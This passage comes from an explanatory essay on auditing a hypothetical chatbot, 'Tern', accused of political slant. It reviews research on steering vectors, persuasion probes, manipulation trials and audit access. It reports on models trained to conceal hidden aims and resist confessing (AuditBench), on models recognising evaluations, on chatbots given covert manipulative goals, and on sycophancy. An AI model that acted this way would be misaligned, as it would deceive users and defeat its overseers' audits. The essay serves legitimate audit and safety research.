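Suppose half of voters ask Tern whether Measure 12 is a good idea. The direction raises the slant of the answers they get by 2 points, but these voters have already made up their minds, so their views don't change. The other half ask which towns would get a bus. Their views would shift 4 points for each point of slant, but the direction doesn't affect answers to that factual question. Across all voters, the average increase in slant is 1 point, and the average shift in views is 2 points per point of slant. Multiplying these averages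 predicts a 2-point effect, but the true effect is zero. If the voters who asked for an opinion were the persuadable ones instead, the true effect would be 4 points.

The direction may also affect more than slant. If removing it makes Tern less friendly, or makes it leave out the bus routes, support could fall for reasons unrelated to the word "modest". Researchers could test this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one intermediate step. They could add a third group of voters who read Tern's original answers after an editor has neutralised only the slanted wording. If support in this group matches support among voters who used Tern without the direction, the wording probably accounts for the effect, but if it matches support among voters who read the unedited answers, the effect comes from something else.

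Editing is harder in a long conversation because a slanted first reply can change what the voter asks next. Unlike a score for the first reply, a trial in which people talk freely to both versions of the model includes this effect.

### A trial that changed a model's activations

In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, while people talked to it for a month. They did this to vary how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking included joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived experiences and showing a personal interest in the user.

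The researchers trained a steering vector on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a more distant one, so that adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. They then applied it at layer 31 at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, and its replies remained about as coherent.

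A system prompt could also be used to make a model friendly, but users can persuade the model to ignore its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, the ratings of prompted models changed by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model's ratings changed by less than 0.25 points, although the researchers tested it at strengths of ±1.5, outside the range they used in the trial. Unsteered Llama changed its style about as easily as the prompted models, so the main analysis compares the two positive strengths with the two negative ones rather than with unsteered Llama.

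The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomised which strength each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions roughly a month later.

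The table gives the average difference between people who used a relationship-seeking version and people who used a relationship-avoiding one in the month-long trial.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
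| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Most of these effects peaked below the strongest setting. Engagement, attachment, the sense of the model as a friend and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a strength of 0.5, and people liked the model less at 1. An investigator who tested only the strongest setting would have underestimated the effect of a milder one.

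Averaging over doses can also hide an effect. At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The share who said goodbye did not differ significantly between positive and negative strengths, but it did vary across the full range of strengths. Goodbyes were most common at moderate friendliness and also fairly common at the coldest setting.

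In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at the end of each week's conversations had grown. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's ratings of brief interactions, which is when a relationship-seeking model has the greatest advantage. If so, training on these ratings could push models towards a style that also changes what people believe about AI.

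Responses also varied between people. The researchers grouped participants by whether their liking for the model rose or fell and whether their sadness when conversations ended rose or fell. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Friendliness produced this pattern in about one additional person out of every 23.

### What people came to believe about AI

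The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to tracing beliefs. Participants answered one question about how conscious AI assistants seem during a conversation, and a separate set about whether AI really is conscious, feels emotions, is aware of its own existence, is hurt by insults and is pleased by thanks. Most participants still thought that AI is not truly conscious, but a month with a friendlier model moved them towards thinking that it is. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so the effect went beyond opinions of the model they had used.

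Unlike most of the other effects, this one increased roughly linearly with the strength of the vector. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to AI as a whole.

A single conversation might also have shifted beliefs, with the shift fading before it was measured, which would fit the data equally well. People in the month-long trial answered the questions right after their last conversation, whereas people in the other study answered about a month after their only one. Asking both groups right after their last conversation and again a month later would distinguish the two explanations.

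It is also unclear which of the model's behaviours changed people's minds. Friendlier versions were more likely to claim feelings and experiences, and participants may have believed those claims. As a side effect, steering also raised the model's average score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so friendlier versions may have persuaded people by agreeing with them more. This is the mediation problem again. The vector changed all of these behaviours together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

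Participants probably could not have separated them either. Among people whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a friendlier version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. They seem to have mistaken friendliness for personalisation.

### From Llama to the chatbots people use

Kirk and colleagues related their steering strengths to real products by giving 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and having GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking each reply was. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama steered at a strength of 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39).

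This allows a rough estimate of the effect an ordinary chatbot might have. The positive strengths average 0.75 and the negative ones −0.75, so the 4.9-point difference in belief about consciousness is spread over a gap of 1.5, or about 3.3 points per unit of strength. At a strength of 0.28, belief would be about 0.9 points higher than with unsteered Llama after a month of weekday conversations. The headline 4.9-point difference is therefore several times larger than the effect to expect from a typical product, even if people respond to its style exactly as they did to Llama's.

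Two chatbots with the same style score may not have the same effect on what people believe, because they could differ in knowledge, length and tact, which might also affect belief. The match is based on only one reply to each prompt and an AI judge's opinion of the style. An equal score also doesn't mean that the commercial model contains a similar direction. The paper describes current models as closest to 0.5, the dose with the greatest impact, but their estimate of 0.28 is just above the midpoint between 0 and 0.5, and the interval extends below that midpoint.

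The trial's main achievement is to link an internal change directly to a change in belief, without multiplying estimates for the steps in between. Everyone in the same topic and memory condition used the same model with the same instructions, and only the strength of the vector differed. Differences in belief between the groups must therefore come from the vector or from chance. This conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate friendliness score, and the measured effect includes whatever happened as people and the model responded to each other over 20 conversations.

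But the researchers added a direction they had trained for the purpose, and no group used a version of the model with that direction removed. Subtracting the vector pushes the model towards coldness, which is different from removing it. The trial therefore doesn't show how much ordinary Llama's effect on its users depends on that direction.

The trial leaves the question of political belief almost entirely open. In the policy conversations, the model always argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. The main results don't cover how that support changed, and the researchers have reserved their tests of moral persuasion and charitable giving for a separate paper. Even a clear result on policy support would only show whether a friendlier advocate is more persuasive. Tern is accused of leaning towards one side, and testing that accusation would require a vector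 for slant.

Researchers with access to Tern could run that version. They would randomly assign each voter to one of four models: the ordinary Tern, Tern with the slant direction removed, Tern with half of the slant direction removed, or Tern with a random direction of the same size removed. They would use the third group to check whether the response is linear in the amount removed, and the fourth to check for any effect of merely disturbing the model. Under the same assumptions as for a staggered launch, about 700 voters in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

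### Probes that detect persuasion

Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so a developer might prefer to monitor the model's internals for signs of persuasion during conversations. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained probes for this purpose on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. One probe estimates whether the listener has been persuaded. Others estimate the listener's personality and whether the persuader is appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

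GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each class. The harder of the two tests used dialogues in which one person tries to get another to donate to charity. These average 20 turns and are labeled with whether the listener decided to donate. Most of them counted as persuasive, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra unpersuasive ones, which means that some test cases were not real conversations.

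In one dialogue, the probe's estimate of persuasion drops sharply when the listener refuses to donate. It rises again in the last two turns, when the parties wish each other a nice day, evidently because the probe had learned to associate friendliness with persuasion. The personality probe made a similar error when it rated a listener as less agreeable for asking a clarifying question.

Across the human dialogues, the persuasion probe worked best around turns 8 to 12, where listeners typically say whether they will donate. It became less accurate when given the rest of the conversation, and so did Llama when the researchers asked it directly. The timing suggests that the probe mostly detects a decision the listener has already announced. The probe could help someone search a million transcripts for the moment when people give in, and it takes very little computation once the activations exist.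 It doesn't show what led to the decision, or whether the listener would have donated without being asked.

The probe also used activations from a model that had not written the dialogues. Llama processed transcripts of two people talking, or of GPT models talking to each other, so its activations represent what a reader can pick up from the text, not the internal causes of the persuader's words. Jaipersaud and colleagues did this for convenience and expect probes to be most useful on the model doing the persuading. Until someone tests that, their results provide little evidence about whether a persuading model's own activations show that it is about to change someone's mind.

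Applied to Tern, such a probe might flag the point where Maria typed "that makes sense". If she read one answer and closed the window, as many voters probably do, the probe would have no reply from her to analyze.

### More manipulation does not reliably mean more belief change

A monitor might instead look for manipulative behaviour by the model. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such behaviour is associated with changes in belief. They distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques) from its efficacy (how much people's beliefs or actions change). Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, personal finance and health.

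About a third of participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to use specific manipulative techniques with half of these people, and to pursue the same kind of goal without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation with the other half. The paper calls both versions "steering", but the researchers changed only the instructions and did not edit the model's activations.

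An AI judge then searched the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed beliefs about policy more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

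The pattern varied by subject. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views people already held, and in health it was better at reversing them. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether the techniques explain those differences. In health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

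People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These correlations are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and causation may run in either direction. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

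Suppose Tern's developer builds an accurate probe for appeals to fear and uses it to eliminate them. Tern would then make fewer attempts at manipulation, which is worthwhile in itself under the definitions that Akbulut and colleagues use. But the developer still couldn't claim that Tern has less influence on voters, and if fear does put people off, Tern might have more. Much of the persuasion in the large UK trials seemed to come from supplying facts, which a probe for manipulation would correctly not flag.

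Researchers can't use readings of a model's internals to measure its influence until they have compared those readings with what happens to people. Doing this once may not be enough, because results in one subject did not predict results in another. Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer who validated a probe on American conversations about tax would have little basis for using it to estimate the effect of health advice in India.

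### Predicting belief change from a conversation

If counting techniques doesn't work, a system might estimate the change in belief directly. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, collected conversations in which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as pushing risky investments, or beneficial. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

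The researchers first had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and that correlation was weak, at 0.14. The other eight correlations fell between −0.05 and 0.04. This confirms that spotting manipulative language and predicting its effect are different tasks. It doesn't directly show that probes on activations would fail, because the scores came from GPT-4o's answers to written questions.

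They then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14 points. Adding the person's demographics and personality raised DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 but made little difference for the other three models.

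A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people, and even that may overstate how much the models' predictions draw on the conversation. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up, so a model given the first rating can predict part of the change without using the dialogue. The errors were also large. By a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the four models' errors were between 20.0 and 21.9 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would give an error of about 22, since that is roughly the standard deviation of the changes. A fair test would compare the models' predictions with those of a simple formula based on the first rating alone.

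Predictions were most accurate when the model combined a harmful aim with personal information about the user, where GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54. They were least accurate when the model used personal information for a beneficial aim, where the four models' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that cruder influence is easier to recognize. If they are right, an automated monitor would perform worst on subtle influence, such as an ordinary answer that calls a tax rise "modest".

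Even a perfect prediction of the change in someone's support would not show that the model caused it. A program might correctly predict that Maria's support would rise by 8 points during her conversation with Tern, but it might have risen just as much if she had spent ten minutes with the voter guide instead. To predict Tern's effect on her, the program would need training on data from a randomised trial, so that it could estimate her support both with and without the conversation. Researchers could test those estimates only as averages across groups of similar people.

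### Telling people while it happens

Some of the same researchers have tested whether exposing a chatbot's tactics reduces their effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people in the US asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a label underneath naming the kind of pressure involved. They could click on the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

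People who saw the disclosures moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than people who didn't. They also rated its advice as more biased and said they were less inclined to act on it. So the effect of a manipulative chatbot depends heavily on what people know about it. This is another reason to distrust a fixed figure for how far a given text moves people.

The result doesn't show that the labels for particular tactics caused the effect, because the comparison group received no warning at all. A single sentence saying that the chatbot had a hidden agenda might have been nearly as effective. A third group given only that sentence would test this. A fourth, with labels on randomly chosen replies, would show whether the labels need to be accurate. That is worth knowing before anyone builds a detector, because if random labels worked equally well, people would be learning general distrust from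 the interface.

The most interesting part for interpretability is how the researchers got the labels. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify tactics from the text. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them scored between 0.01 and 0.11. The researchers therefore had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim in a private plan before each reply, and took the labels from the plan.

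This worked because the researchers had built the chatbot and instructed it to write down its plans. A company that wanted to influence voters would not publish such plans, and a model whose political lean came from training might have no plan to write down. Probes might supply the missing labels from the model's activations, but someone would have to train them on examples with known tactics and show that they do better than the classifier that used only the text.

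A developer could also use disclosure to test how slanted wording affects real readers. It could show half of Tern's users a note saying that "modest" is the chatbot's own description and that the tax would rise by a stated amount. If support for Measure 12 ended up lower among those users than among the rest, the word or the missing figure had probably been influencing people. This test would not require access to the model's internals.

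### When the one persuaded is also a model

Persuasion is easier to study when the listener is a model, because researchers can trace a change in its answer through its layers, as in the sycophancy experiments. If the speaker is also a model, they can trace changes inside both. They could remove a direction from the speaker, see which words change, and then find which of those words alter the listener's activations and final answer.

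Researchers can also restart the listener model from exactly the same state and rerun the conversation without the suspect sentence. They can then see the outcome with and without it, which is impossible for Maria, and repeat each run enough times to average out the randomness. They can therefore tell how often an individual model, and not just a group, would have held a view without a particular message.

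Researchers could use language models to simulate voters, including Maria. Tracing the whole path from a direction in Tern to a simulated vote could then take only an afternoon. That path would show how a language model responds to the word "modest", but people may respond to it for other reasons or not at all. Models that tried to predict real people's belief changes had limited accuracy even with the full transcripts, which is a reason to be cautious about simulated voters. They might still help researchers choose which of a thousand candidate directions to test on people first.

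## What access an audit of influence needs

Removing a direction from Tern's activations or repeating part of its training requires the developer's help, which a developer accused of swaying a vote may refuse. Some people conclude that nobody can audit a chatbot's influence, because the models are opaque. "Opaque" can mean that nobody can fully explain a model's internals, that the developer hasn't disclosed how it trained and instructed the model, or that outsiders have no record of who received which answers.

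Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others. Disclosure can't explain those choices, because the developer doesn't understand them either. But Tern's developer knows what the system prompt said and which data it used, and it may still have the logs.

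| What is missing | Who could supply it | Link it blocks | What investigators can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the internals | Nobody yet, in full | From internal state to answer | Rate the answers for slant and test in a trial whether they move readers |
| The training data, training choices and system prompt | The developer | From data and instructions to internal state | Compare versions of Tern from outside and see when the slant changed |
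| Records of who received which answers | The developer, or users for their own accounts | From answer to exposure | Estimate exposure from surveys and volunteers' accounts |

The lack of an explanation for how a model produces its answers is the smallest obstacle to an audit of influence, though it is the most familiar complaint. Doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain decades before anyone explained how, and a trial can likewise test whether Tern's answers change beliefs without explaining how Tern produces them. Missing exposure records are a bigger obstacle, because even someone who understood every number in Tern's weights couldn't tell how many voters had asked it about the ballot measure.

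Secrecy about training matters mainly because Tern's accusers blame the training, and outsiders can't test that by asking Tern questions.

### What auditors can learn by asking

Auditors with black-box access can send a system questions and read its answers, but see nothing else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. Black-box testing works whatever the model's design and is easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if auditors test the product voters use, with the same instructions, safeguards and memory. The Princeton researchers worked through people's own accounts for this reason.

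Outsiders may also notice things the developer misses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while users and external researchers often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. Tern's developer might test it thoroughly with new accounts and never see what it tells a voter who has complained to it about bus timetables for two years.

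### What auditors gain from access to the inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. They distinguish white-box access, which lets auditors inspect the weights and activations and train the model further, from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

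They argue that a developer who knows the test questions can change those answers without correcting the underlying flaw. Tern's developer could add a filter that gives a neutral reply whenever someone types "Measure 12". An auditor would then find nothing wrong, but a voter who asked "will petrol cost more next year?" might still get a slanted answer. Auditors with access to the system's internals could switch off the filter and test the model by itself.

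Information about how the developer trained Tern would also help auditors decide where to look. If most of the people who rated its answers lived in large cities, for example, auditors might check its answers about public transport first.

Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users according to whether they are conservative or liberal. Questioning the model can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. They argue that if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations which kind of user was talking, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way.

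In practice, the test may rarely give such a clear result. Models seem to represent political perspective, so the classifier would probably succeed, but its success wouldn't show that the model uses what the classifier detects.

Access to activations may be more useful for checking the audit itself. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. These descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was being evaluated on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. They suggested this even when Claude almost never mentioned a test in its replies. If Tern recognised an auditor's tidy list of ballot questions as a test, it might answer more carefully than it would for Maria. Auditors could use activations to detect this, but they would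 still have to compare Tern's answers with those in real conversations to find out whether recognising the test had changed them.

Developers object that auditors might leak the weights or trade secrets. To reduce this risk without denying access, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could write their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site. But if Tern's developer runs the tests, auditors also need a way to verify that it ran them on the version voters used.

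### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can compare kinds of access by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that rated its answers, even where that system rated answers wrongly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden aim.

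The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The exercise therefore supports giving auditors such access, but it can't show whether the weights or the data helped the teams succeed. Amodei writes that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. With only four teams and one model, luck and skill could also have affected the results.

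AuditBench allows a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Two of the behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, resemble a political slant. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right.

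| What the investigator could use | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods relied on a second AI model to generate varied prompts, and none of them used the audited model's internals. On the versions that were easiest to audit, tools that examine the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions trained more strongly not to confess, these tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

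The best methods require control over how the software presents text to the model, which a normal chat window doesn't offer, so these results don't show that an ordinary user can audit a chatbot as well as its developer can. Outsiders wouldn't need Tern's weights to use these methods on it, but they would need the developer's permission.

The investigator also used some tools badly. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The investigator never tried the unassisted version of text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Human experts might learn more from the internal tools.

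Internal tools did help with one of the political behaviours. In one version that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But the investigator found it in 15 of 16 with two of the black-box methods.

Tern's accusers, by contrast, already know which behaviour they are looking for. A tool that is poor at discovering an unknown bias might still show what causes a known one, but AuditBench doesn't test that.

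In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals help an auditor work out the rule behind its decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted the model's other decisions.

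When the models' explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were not truthful, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (the layer-by-layer readout from the sycophancy study) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the other tools mostly detected which facts the model had read, while gradients detected which facts determined the decision.

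They also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

0 ≤ gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ · I).

Here I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor can learn from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. If I is 0.005 nats, the tool improves even a perfect auditor's prediction accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Auditors who claim that an internal tool revealed Tern's lean should therefore show how well they could have predicted its answers without the tool.

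The test models may distort such comparisons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Pando's training had damaged its models' ability to chat. The researchers retrained 80 of these models to follow the same hidden rules, using a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The damage may therefore explain part of the logit lens's poor result in Pando, although the evidence is correlational.

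These test models also differ from commercial chatbots in that their behaviours were planted deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerged diffusely. If Tern's lean came from thousands of small preferences among its raters, success on a benchmark would be weak evidence that auditors could find it.

### How much to expect from interpretability

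In his essay, Amodei wants researchers to be able to examine a model much as an MRI scan examines a patient, with a high probability of catching a wide range of faults. He would bet strongly on this happening within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His evidence includes the discovery of more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He opposes legally requiring such scans for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

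Hendrycks and Hiscott reject much of this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They also argue that if a paragraph could explain an advanced model's terabytes of weights, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

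They add that years of investment have produced almost nothing of lasting use. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that seemed to perform one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is strongest against attempts to trace a model's whole reasoning. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns spread across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Finding and removing a slant direction in Tern is an example of this method. It doesn't require a complete account of how Tern reasons, so investigators could accept most of the criticism and still run the experiment. The warning about unusual cases still applies, because a direction found in general texts about taxes might fail to capture a slant that appears only in answers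 about buses.

Some of the field's leading researchers have since adopted more modest aims. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and developing new ones only if those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes", which he calls boring but effective. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cites a case at Anthropic in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic likewise describes its early work as mapping mechanisms and says it now increasingly applies its methods to real models.

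An audit of this year's vote has to use methods that work now, even if Amodei turns out to be right about what interpretability will eventually achieve.

### What the law gives an auditor

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more access than it gives independent researchers. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to test them. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation does not give outside researchers a right to inspect models. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, but it is far too general to identify the documents behind one answer.

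The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. It also provides for outside evaluators. But the code addresses strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, so an unintended lean such as Tern's might fall outside it.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers access to records of exposure. It lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to elections. This applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can therefore get data about a chatbot more easily if it is part of a designated service, such as a search engine. A separate chatbot that searches the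 web might qualify as a search engine, but researchers couldn't request its data under the Act until the Commission designated it.

Neither law would help much with a vote in an American state. Tern's accusers would need a court order or the developer's cooperation.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Whether such evaluators could investigate a case like Tern's would depend on the terms they work under. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator who can inspect the weights but not the conversation logs, or who can't publish without the developer's approval, couldn't settle the accusation.

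Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much auditors have to rely on the company's statements. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Until they are, an auditor who receives Tern's logs from its developer can't be certain that the logs are complete.

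They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, for instance when a developer edits the system prompt, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Records to keep before anyone makes an accusation

Investigators can't recover most of this evidence after a vote if nobody kept it. The following list would cover most of the chain.

| Record | What it makes possible | Privacy cost | Likely objection |
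|---|---|---|---|
| Every released version of the weights, filters, search settings and system prompt, with dates | Rerunning October's Tern with one part changed | Very low | Thieves might steal old weights, and published prompts help people evade safeguards |
| Copies of the pages Tern retrieved | Testing whether a page tilted an answer | Low, unless searches reveal who asked | Storage costs and copyright |
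| Exposure logs showing topic, date, region, version and rated slant | Estimating how many voters received leaning answers | High, because questions about politics can reveal people's views | A government or court could demand them |
| A random group of users kept on the previous version | Estimating what the new version did to opinion | Moderate, because researchers have to survey people | The company would be experimenting on voters |
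| Activations from a sample of answers | Checking what the model computed at the time | High, because activations can reveal the text behind them | Enormous files |

The developer can make the first record credible without publishing its weights. On the day of each release, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. If it later gave auditors a different version, the codes wouldn't match. The hash wouldn't prove that users had received that version, so auditors should also save some answers during the campaign and check whether the stored version can reproduce them.

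A developer could keep its exposure logs on its own servers and release only totals with random noise added. Suppose Tern's developer counts how many people in each county received an answer about Measure 12, includes each person at most once, and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count. Including Maria would then change the probability of any published total by at most about 11%, so someone who saw the total could learn almost nothing about her from it. The noise is about 0.3% of the count in a county with 5,000 such users, but it makes the count useless in a county with 12. Each further table about the same people weakens the protection, so the developer would have to choose carefully which tables to publish.

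Totals can't connect an answer to a change in one person's belief. For that, researchers need volunteers who share their conversations and take surveys. Princeton CITP let participants read every answer before sharing it and hide any part, and ran software to remove sensitive information. A similar panel for Tern would protect privacy much better than a full log, but it would be less representative, since people with something embarrassing in their chats might decline to join.

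A randomised holdout would compare versions the same way a staggered launch would. If Tern had two million users in the state and its developer kept a random 5% on the old version, the holdout group would contain 100,000 people. To detect a half-point difference, 11,000 of them, or about 11%, would have to complete both surveys.

Keeping some users on the old version can be criticized as an experiment on voters, and the objection is serious, especially just before an election. But a developer that releases a new version to everyone also exposes voters to an untested influence, and learns less about it. The developer should use only versions it considers fit for release, ask users to consent to the surveys, and never create a slanted version for the experiment. It should be free to end the holdout if the old version has a safety problem.

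I would give up the record of activations first. If Tern has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each and stores each number in two bytes, a 500-token answer produces about 131 megabytes of activations, and a million such answers produce 131 terabytes. Investigators can recalculate nearly the same activations from the saved weights and the full text of a conversation. If the developer has to delete the text for privacy reasons, it could first run a slant probe and keep only the score. The score takes up almost no space and reveals much less about the user than the text does, but investigators couldn't use it to look for a kind of slant that nobody had thought of before the vote.
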